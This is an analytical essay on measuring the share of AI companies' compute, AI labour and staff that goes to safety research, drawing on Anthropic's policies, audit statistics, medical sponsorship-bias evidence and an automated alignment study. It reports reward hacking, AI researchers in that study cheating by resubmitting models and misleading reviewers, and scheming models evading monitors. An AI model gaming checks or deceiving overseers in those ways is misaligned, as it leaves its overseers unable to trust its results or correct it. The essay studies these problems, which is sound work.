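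The new policy sets no share of compute or staff for safety, but it assigns a designated officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". The chief executive and this officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to have no financial stake in the company. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

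Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy and record what has changed, which makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly than it was at OpenAI in 2023, but not much harder to abandon one openly. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests on trust, because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. Later revisions have strengthened some checks. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

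### The public log of goals

The rewrite also introduced the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals for safety work, most with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its own progress. The only stated penalty for missing them is reputational. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly".

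The roadmap's main strength is that Anthropic logs each change with a date and usually a reason. It also keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals*, so outsiders can compare what the company planned with what it did. For example, Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters almost three months early. In 24 comparisons with the best attempts by outside participants, the system won 23 and tied one. In May the company postponed part of a long-term security project from 15 May to 30 September to put the staff and money into more urgent security improvements.

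The most important entry concerns alignment. Anthropic aimed to check a representative sample of its training data by 1 October 2026 against its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It also planned to test its alignment assessments thoroughly, probably by using them on models it had deliberately made misaligned. On 19 October it retired the goal. It reported that the constitution was up to date and that it had carried out the assessments, but that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped the routine check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

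The check may have found nothing because it was redundant, as Anthropic said, or because it was too weak, and the log doesn't contain enough detail to tell which. Anthropic said it wanted more time to consider which alignment goals would be most effective. After the change, the roadmap had dated goals for security, misuse, policy and the monitoring of internal development, but none for alignment, where the only remaining item was a continuing plan to keep the public constitution current.

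Anthropic deserves credit for keeping the log, because nobody outside the company would know this without it. Still, none of the goals commits Anthropic to an amount of compute or labour, so it could complete every item while the share of its AI researchers working on safety fell.

### Moving staff and delaying a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced measures that Anthropic had already begun. In recent months the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for the indefinite future, and it was now moving more than 100 others. They came mainly from the teams that train its models and make them run efficiently (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The latest group included several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

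Moving experienced engineers to safety work tells outsiders more than a statement of priorities, because managers don't easily give them up. A hundred people would be a tenth of a capability staff of 1,000 but only a twentieth of one of 2,000, so outsiders also need to know the size of that staff. The reports also give one total for several kinds of work, including security. A purely commercial company would pay for some security anyway, because the model weights are among its most valuable property. An auditor should ask how many of the transferred employees do alignment research, and whether they will still be doing it in a year.

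Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

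The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The group suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because research continues during the delay. Staff can improve their methods in smaller experiments, so the large run starts later but with a better design. Amodei acknowledges this in a footnote, but he expects smaller-scale research to make up only "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

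The two estimates measure different things. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and a company a few months ahead could lose a good part of that lead in six weeks. Lifland estimates how much longer the world has before AI becomes dangerous. Both could be roughly right, in which case Anthropic is giving up a good part of its lead for very little extra time. Lifland's figure leaves out any progress the company makes on security and alignment during those weeks, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the delay. The same group estimates that the 14-day waiting period Anthropic announced in the same essay would slow development more if the company kept to it throughout.

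A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and be using the chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders could settle the question if they knew what Anthropic did between November and January with the chips reserved for the run, and when it had originally planned to start the run. For now they have only the company's account of both.

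### What the promises cost

A promise constrains a company if it makes the company do something it would otherwise have avoided. OpenAI's pledge didn't require it to do anything on the day it was made, and it came with an appeal to machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs on the new team. The company could get publicity and recruits immediately and decide about the compute later. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That doesn't require it to do anything either, since every company has that freedom.

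Some of Anthropic's other choices have been expensive. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the company's retreats, including heavy spending on accelerating AI research and the abandoned commitment to stop. In October Amodei replied with a list of the company's sacrifices, including strict biological filters, a delayed model release and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), who compares the two lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

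Those sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are little evidence of support for alignment research, because none of the items in Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's list gives it more researchers or compute. The measures announced in November are more relevant. Besides moving staff and delaying the training run, Anthropic had restricted the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, Rojas reports. Such a restriction can slow capability research directly, because employees have to work without a tool that would speed them up.

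Transferring engineers to safety may slow capability work only a little, because the remaining staff can give some of the engineers' work to AI systems. The transferred engineers can achieve much more on alignment with a large allocation of AI labour and compute than with a small one. If most of the AI labour stays on capability work, a company can move a hundred people to safety and barely change the balance of its research.

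## Measuring how AI labour and computing power are divided

An auditor checking whether a company has changed that balance would have to count its compute, the work its AI systems do and its technical staff, then divide each total among customers, capability research, safety research and overhead. Overhead covers idle chips, failed jobs, internal tools and administration. The table shows these divisions for a hypothetical company. Its middle column counts only the work AI systems do for the company itself, so the customer row in that column covers jobs such as maintaining products.

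| Use | Compute | Work done by AI systems | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 35 per cent | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Capability research | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Safety research | 5 per cent | 4 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Overhead | 10 per cent | 16 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Safety as a share of all research | 9 per cent | 6 per cent | 20 per cent |

The last row leaves out customers and overhead, so safety's share rises from 5 per cent of all compute to 9 per cent of research compute (5 ÷ (50 + 5) ≈ 0.09). The company could truthfully advertise a safety share of 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 or 20 per cent, and a competitor with an identical programme could pick a different figure.

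### What each measure misses

Compute is the easiest of the three to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running a finished one. This distinction used to be a fair guide to which chips served customers, but an AI system doing research is also a finished model running on chips. A provider that sees a model writing code can't tell whether a customer or the company asked for it.

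A compute share also understates work that needs few chips, such as theory. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic said of its own figures that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't show the total effort. This caveat is fair while people do most of the thinking, but it weakens as AI systems, which need chips even for theory, take over the research.

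Chip-hours also differ in value. A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, and chip-hours are worth less when other teams can interrupt the job than when it has a guaranteed place in the queue. An auditor should convert chip-hours to a common unit and record which teams get priority.

AI labour has no standard unit. A company can count running time, but this makes a slow agent appear to do more work than a fast one. It can count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, but a long-winded agent then looks productive. It can value the usage at the price a customer would pay, which partly accounts for the model's quality, but prices change from month to month. Completed tasks come closest to what matters, although someone has to decide what counts as a task and whether the agent finished it. Suppose safety research gets 10 per cent of the AI usage, but agents succeed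 half as often as they do in capability research because the problems are harder to define. Safety research would then account for only about 5 per cent of the completed tasks.

Two teams with the same usage may also have different models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. A safety team still using the March system in October might have finished half as many tasks from the same number of attempts. The comparison is rough, since researchers may have handed over different tasks as the agents improved. But a company could give its safety team an older model without changing any figure in the table, so an auditor needs to know when each team got each model and how much of it the team could use.

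Differences in access to new models can also favour safety research. A company may let safety staff test a new model before anyone else uses it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, would give them a short head start on capability researchers.

Staff numbers are easy to collect, and outsiders can partly check them against job titles. They are the least informative measure of automated research, because a person directing fifty agents counts the same as a person directing none, but they give some idea of how many people are available to judge the safety work.

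### What companies have published

Anthropic appears to be the only leading company that has published the share of its compute used for safety. It estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate covered only 13 to 20 July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable figure, and no company appears to have published the share of its AI labour used for safety.

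The 6 per cent figure relies on what Gan calls "best-effort labels". It also covers only one week, and a single large training run can change the share. If safety used 6 out of 100 units of compute that week, and a training run using 40 units then ended and left its chips idle or serving customers, the safety share would rise to 10 per cent with no increase in safety research.

Anthropic's registration statement gives some information about the larger total, but it describes the company's compute as one fungible pool, so a better breakdown may be hard to get. According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company would therefore have to start keeping different accounts before an auditor could fill in the compute column.

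Gan calculates from the financial statements that compute for paying customers was at most 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The remainder, at least 73 per cent in that half-year, includes compute for free users and the company's internal use, so it shouldn't be read as the share spent on research.

If all of the 73 per cent had gone to research, a safety share of 6 per cent of research would be about 4.4 per cent of all compute. If research took only half of all compute, the safety share would be 3 per cent of the total. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.56 billion, four times as much as a year earlier. The higher estimate would be about $240 million of that expense. These estimates are rough because they combine data from one week in July with accounts covering months,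 and chip use with spending.

Safety's share of research compute can also rise because research receives a smaller share of the company's total compute. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received 5 per cent of all compute spending in both years, its share of research and development compute spending would have risen from 6.7 to 10 per cent. The company could present this as a 50 per cent increase in its commitment to safety.

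Companies don't agree on what to count in their total computing power. Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for this computing capacity and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked 20 per cent of the revenue. If a company has 100 units of compute of its own and uses 5 for safety, including 20 units at a cloud partner lowers the safety share from 5 to 4.2 per cent. One could reasonably exclude this capacity, since the developer may be unable to move it to research. An auditor comparing two companies should apply the same rule to both.

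OpenAI has published more about how heavily its researchers use AI. Its September report charted the median researcher's daily use, and Willison (2026), a software developer, called that chart the best illustration of how widely coding agents had spread at the company. By the November report, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI presumably spends less to run its own models than it charges customers.

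The median is a poor guide to total usage, because a few people running thousands of agents could account for most of it. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have given separate figures for safety and capability researchers. Publishing a median for each group would take little more effort, and would show whether a typical safety researcher gets as much AI labour as a typical capability researcher.

Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, meaning that it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. IT之家 reports that the figure was for August and had been below 1 per cent in February. To produce the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into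 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how much of each task AI was doing, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation.

This method has an obvious weakness, since the company uses its own model to grade its own model's work. But it also shows that Anthropic could publish how its AI labour is divided. It has already sorted the tasks, so it would only need to mark each category as safety, capability or mixed, and report how much AI usage went to each. Companies may object that details about their research help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The percentage of AI usage that goes to safety reveals far less than a description of a training method.

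Without such figures, outsiders can count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) compared companies' publications with their reputations for safety and found a "very robust" downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's publications. The author acknowledged that Anthropic's capability teams might just have started publishing more, with no change in the safety share of the research itself. A paper that took a week also counts the same as one that took a year, and a company can keep its best capability research secret. Publication counts are therefore better evidence of what companies choose to publicise than of what their AI researchers work on.

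### When safety research makes models more capable

All these shares depend on someone labelling each job as safety or capability. Lifland and colleagues expect that regulators would find this very difficult, because the company knows more about the work than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of the two. Safety research can also produce capability gains, called spillover, in several ways.

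Training on human feedback is the best-known case of alignment work that also improves the product. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The trained model was better aligned, in the sense that it did more of what users wanted, and this also made it the better product for customers.

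Fixes for reward hacking have a similar effect. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted, as when a coding model changes the tests instead of repairing the program. Researchers may respond by hiding the tests, checking the program in a second way or penalising the model for tampering. If the fix works, the model becomes more trustworthy. It also learns to write better code, because it can no longer earn a high score without a working program.

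Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, may spill over into capability work later and in another team. Researchers looking for internal signs that a model is deceiving someone might develop a tool that traces an answer back to the patterns that produced it. A capability researcher can then use the tool to learn why the model makes mistakes in arithmetic. An auditor may examine the original project before anyone has thought of this second use.

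Large-scale monitoring raises a different problem because it catches dangerous behaviour but also allows a company to run far more AI agents than people could watch. At Anthropic, one system checks agents' actions before they take effect. IT之家 reports that in August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and that the system had blocked about 0.002 per cent of the actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person.

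If the company counts this monitoring as safety research, the safety share can stay the same while capability work grows, because each added capability agent comes with some monitoring. For example, if a company doubles its capability compute from 95 units to 190 and its monitoring from 5 to 10, the safety share is still 5 per cent, although nobody has done any new safety research. An auditor should list monitoring separately in the account.

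Nobody has reliably measured how much a whole company's safety research spills over into capability. In one scenario, Lifland and colleagues assume that safety research using 25 per cent of a company's compute would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent spent on capability directly. At that rate, the hypothetical company's 5 per cent for safety would add the equivalent of 1 per cent to the 50 per cent it spends on capability. This spillover wouldn't matter much at today's shares, but it would matter if a company moved most of its research to safety to slow down. In Gan's model, a regulator setting a fixed division of compute gains more from knowing whether safety work advances capability than from knowing how productive the safety work is.

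There are benefits in the other direction too. Gan assumes as a baseline that half of what a company learns about safety at its usual safety share needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. If that is roughly right, a low safety share understates how much the company is learning. But the company would learn those things anyway, so they don't justify crediting it with extra effort.

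### The "Safetywashing" study

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether progress on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing models) was separate from progress in capability. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on common capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score for each model. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one capability test usually did well on the others. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score. A correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models always scored as safer, 0 that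 there was no relationship, and −1 that more capable models always scored as less safe.

For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the correlation with capability was about 0.8. A company could therefore improve its score on this safety test just by training a more capable model. For WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, the correlation was nearly −0.9, because more capable models also know more about dangerous subjects. Some other safety measures were only weakly correlated with capability.

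The researchers recommended that anyone who creates a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, and that safety research should concentrate on problems that greater capability doesn't solve by itself. When a company justifies a project by citing a rising safety score, an auditor can therefore ask whether the score would have risen anyway with the next model.

The study isn't enough to decide how to label a particular job. A high correlation across models doesn't show that research on truthfulness makes models more capable, since larger training runs could raise both scores. A property can also be important for safety even if it improves with capability. The numbers come from models from 2024 or earlier, so an auditor would have to recalculate them for current ones.

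More recent proposals call for examining the research instead of the test scores. Lifland and colleagues suggest that auditors could confirm that compute went to safety research and estimate what the company would gain by building any capability findings into its frontier models. They lean towards requiring companies to publish the work, which would reduce the need to classify it. Estimating the gain is a better test of spillover than a benchmark correlation, but auditors would need to understand the company's training methods almost as well as its own staff do.

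### Five projects and three tests

Auditors who agree on all the facts about a project can still label it differently because they apply different tests. One may ask why the team started the work, another what the work mainly achieved, and a third whether the company would have paid for it for commercial reasons alone. The table applies these tests to five realistic projects.

| Project | Stated purpose | Main effect | Would commercial reasons alone justify it? |
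|---|---|---|---|
| Train small models to deceive their overseers, then see whether safety tests detect it | Safety | Safety | Probably not |
| Stop a coding model from tampering with the tests that grade it | Safety and better code | Both | Yes |
| Trace false answers to patterns inside a model | Safety | Unclear until someone uses the findings | Possibly |
| Build a monitor for the company's own coding agents | Safety | Fewer accidents and more agents running unattended | Largely |
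| Use human ratings to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests and answer others better | Safety and sales | Both | Yes |

All five projects could count as safety research if judged by their stated purpose, but only the first clearly does under the commercial test. If the projects used equal amounts of compute, the company could report that all of it went to safety, and a critic could reply that only a fifth did, without either getting a fact wrong.

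The commercial test is the most informative one for judging a conflict of interest because it identifies the work a company is most tempted to neglect, but it is too strict as a general definition. A fix for reward hacking can prevent serious harm even if it also helps sell software, and the company should still get credit for it as safety work. The best solution is to publish both a broad share that includes mixed projects and a narrow share limited to work with little commercial value. If the broad share rises while the narrow one falls, the company is probably doing more commercially valuable safety research and less of the rest.

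### How labels go wrong without a lie

A company doesn't have to falsify records to report a generous safety share. It can get one through accounting choices that each look defensible:

- It labels jobs by team, so everything the alignment team runs counts as safety, including work it does to help with a product launch.
- It records a project's purpose at the start and never changes the label, even after the method becomes part of ordinary training.
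- It counts the tests a model must pass before release as safety research, although it would run many of them for any product.
- It charges part of a large training run to safety because one stage of the run taught the model to refuse harmful requests.
- It leaves failed experiments and idle chips out of capability research by calling them overhead, which makes the denominator smaller.
- It lets employees or AI researchers label their own jobs, and they choose "safety" for mixed work because safety projects get approval more easily.
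- It measures several weeks and publishes a typical one, where "typical" turns out to mean a week without a large capability run.

Some of these choices can also make the safety share look too low. For example, a company that labels work by team will miss safety work done by its capability staff. An auditor should therefore ask for the written rules and check whether the company changed them between reports, since even a flawed rule allows a fair comparison over time if it stays the same.

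### Checking a sample of jobs

Checking every job would be impractical at a company that runs thousands of them, but an auditor can learn a good deal from a random sample. Suppose the auditor examines 200 jobs that the company has labelled as safety and finds that 30 were really capability work. The estimated error rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05,

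so the true rate is probably between 10 and 20 per cent. If the company had reported a safety share of 6 per cent of research compute and all jobs were the same size, the corrected share would be about 5.1 per cent, with a range from 4.8 to 5.4.

In practice, jobs vary widely in size. If each of the 30 mislabelled jobs used five times as much compute as each of the other 170, they would account for 150 of 320 units, or 47 per cent of the compute in the sample. The corrected safety share would then be only about 3.2 per cent. To catch this, the auditor should select jobs with probability proportional to the compute they used.

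The auditor also has to look for safety work among the jobs labelled as capability. These make up 94 per cent of research compute in this example, so if 1 per cent of that compute really went to safety, the safety share would rise by about 0.9 points, cancelling the correction from 6 to 5.1 per cent. Errors this rare are hard to measure. A sample of 200 capability jobs might contain two, which would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, so this sample should be several times larger than the sample of jobs labelled as safety.

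These margins cover only chance variation in which jobs were sampled. A second auditor applying the commercial test to the same 200 safety jobs might classify 50 of them as capability work instead of 30, giving an error rate of 25 per cent rather than 15. Examining 2,000 jobs would shrink the first auditor's margin to about 1.6 points but leave the two auditors ten points apart. The auditors should agree on written rules before they see the sample, have two people label each job independently, and publish how often the two disagreed.

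## Checking safety research done by the company's own AI

An auditor who confirms that a company gives a fair share of its AI labour to safety research still doesn't know whether the findings are correct. The company judges the findings itself, and it usually wants to release the model it is testing. Its staff therefore have much more reason to look for mistakes in an experiment that suggests the model is dangerous than in one that suggests it is safe.

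This uneven scrutiny does harm even when everyone is honest. Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which 50 are dangerous, and random errors make each test wrong one time in ten. On average, the tests clear five dangerous models by mistake. If the company retests every model that failed and accepts the new result, it clears an average of 4.5 more dangerous models. Another round of retests brings the total to between 13 and 14, nearly three times the original number. Using AI to do the research makes it easier to run one more test.

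A company can also judge its evidence cautiously. In the risk report that disclosed the lapse in its biological-weapons filters, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised the estimate to reflect uncertainty but said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the higher rating, but it could have kept the lower one on the same evidence.

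### Sponsorship bias in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how research results differ when a company has a stake in them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that each compared drug or medical device studies run or funded by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

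The reviewers expressed each comparison as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means sponsorship made no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
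| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies found the same. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figures on harms are too uncertain to show anything.

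Sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of method. They were better at blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). The reviewers found no difference in how studies assigned patients to groups, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Cochrane concluded that standard assessments could not explain the bias.

A sponsor can influence a study without breaking any rule of method, because it chooses the question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be technically excellent and never reveal that a competitor's drug works better. An AI company has the same freedom when it decides which dangers its AI systems will test for.

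The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found the same pattern among 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Part of this gap may be harmless, since a company may pay for a trial alone when it already has good reason to think the drug works. But that explanation doesn't account for why sponsored studies more often reach conclusions that don't match their results.

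The percentages don't carry over to AI, but the warning about method does, because a technically sound safety study can still mislead if the company chose a convenient question or drew too strong a conclusion. In some ways AI companies have more control than drug companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data that scientists need to study their products, and also fund much of the research. An AI company can also keep retraining a model until it passes, while a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Outsiders do little research on unreleased frontier models, so nobody could compare company studies with independent ones the way the Cochrane reviewers did.

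Anyone with the model, the code and enough compute can repeat an AI experiment within days, while repeating a drug trial may take years. But outsiders can do this only if the company gives them all three.

### Anthropic's test of AI researchers

Anthropic's optimism in August about automating the alignment stage of training came from a study done through its fellowship programme. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known failures in small models from other developers.

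| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Model the AI researchers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
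| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
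| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the existing research. Five AI researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each one read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, and chose a training method. It wrote a short paper describing the method, which the system froze before any results came in so nobody could change the reasoning afterwards. The AI researcher then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five could see it, and the next attempt began.

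The AI researchers were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, use a larger model to generate training data, or use any data from the tests. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code to enforce these rules. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

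(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would therefore get 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method could not succeed by doing well on one benchmark alone. For each failure, there was one further benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. The study also used Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system plays out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour.

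On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and improved the Petri results in almost every comparison. But the failures did not disappear, and in two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system achieved only 23 and 29 per cent of the possible improvement.

The study compared the AI researchers with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea made no clear difference. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared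 with $150 for a person, so five AI researchers working for 48 hours would cost less than one person working for eight hours.

However, the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck helped it more. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about 5 points better than it is, and the best of four about 2 points better. The study is good evidence that AI systems can search through many methods cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people.

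A smaller experiment came closer to the companies' plan, in which one model helps align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on Petri. The released model scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, whereas nobody had used Petri to choose a method in the main experiments. The result may therefore partly reflect skill at passing that audit.

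Some of the AI researchers cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the AI researcher had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. A company does the same thing when it retests only the models that fail. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer, and some cheated in more than one way. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm cheating by other copies of the same model, so the 2.4 per cent excludes any cheating that the model missed.

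Chen and colleagues state several further limits:

- The results may not extend to research that has no benchmark or automated audit.
- Good scores may not predict how a model behaves in real use, and further training on other tasks could undo the improvement.
- The study covered ten failures and three kinds of capability, so a method could do damage that nobody measured.
- Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have produced better ideas than the 28 participants did.

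They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability when failures appear only after an AI system has worked for days, because each experiment then takes much longer.

Anthropic's blog presents the same study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper omits "reliably", limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and describes the methods as "largely" preserving capability, a qualifier missing from parts of the blog. The differences are small, but the Cochrane review found the same kind of gap between results and conclusions, and a director or journalist is more likely to read the blog than the paper.

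### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Chen and colleagues chose problems with agreed tests partly because of a warning published in May by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of them is secretly pursuing a goal of its own (scheming).

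The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is scheming. Researchers can't measure this directly by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. These judgements have no agreed standard of success, and people make systematic errors in them. Training a research AI on more human feedback doesn't solve this, because the AI learns to produce work that people approve of, and the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

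Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors of judgement to be harder to find than those of human researchers. An AI researcher may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. It can also produce more work than anyone can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Later experiments expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but a company may discover a mistake in alignment research only after it has deployed a dangerous model.

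Studies that are each done correctly can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing that a model is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all miss it, the chance rises to about one in twenty. Another ninety studies based on the same assumption would not bring it below 5 per cent.

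Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they share weights and training. Anthropic's study offers some evidence of this. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking, 95 per cent did. The AI researchers could read each other's results, which encouraged them to converge, but human research teams do that too.

A company's risk report can have the same weakness. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds that many claims in an Anthropic report depend on the assumption that its models are unlikely to misbehave without the monitoring catching them. Under that assumption, a lack of observed misbehaviour is evidence of safety, but if the monitoring is worse than Anthropic thinks, all those claims become weaker at once.

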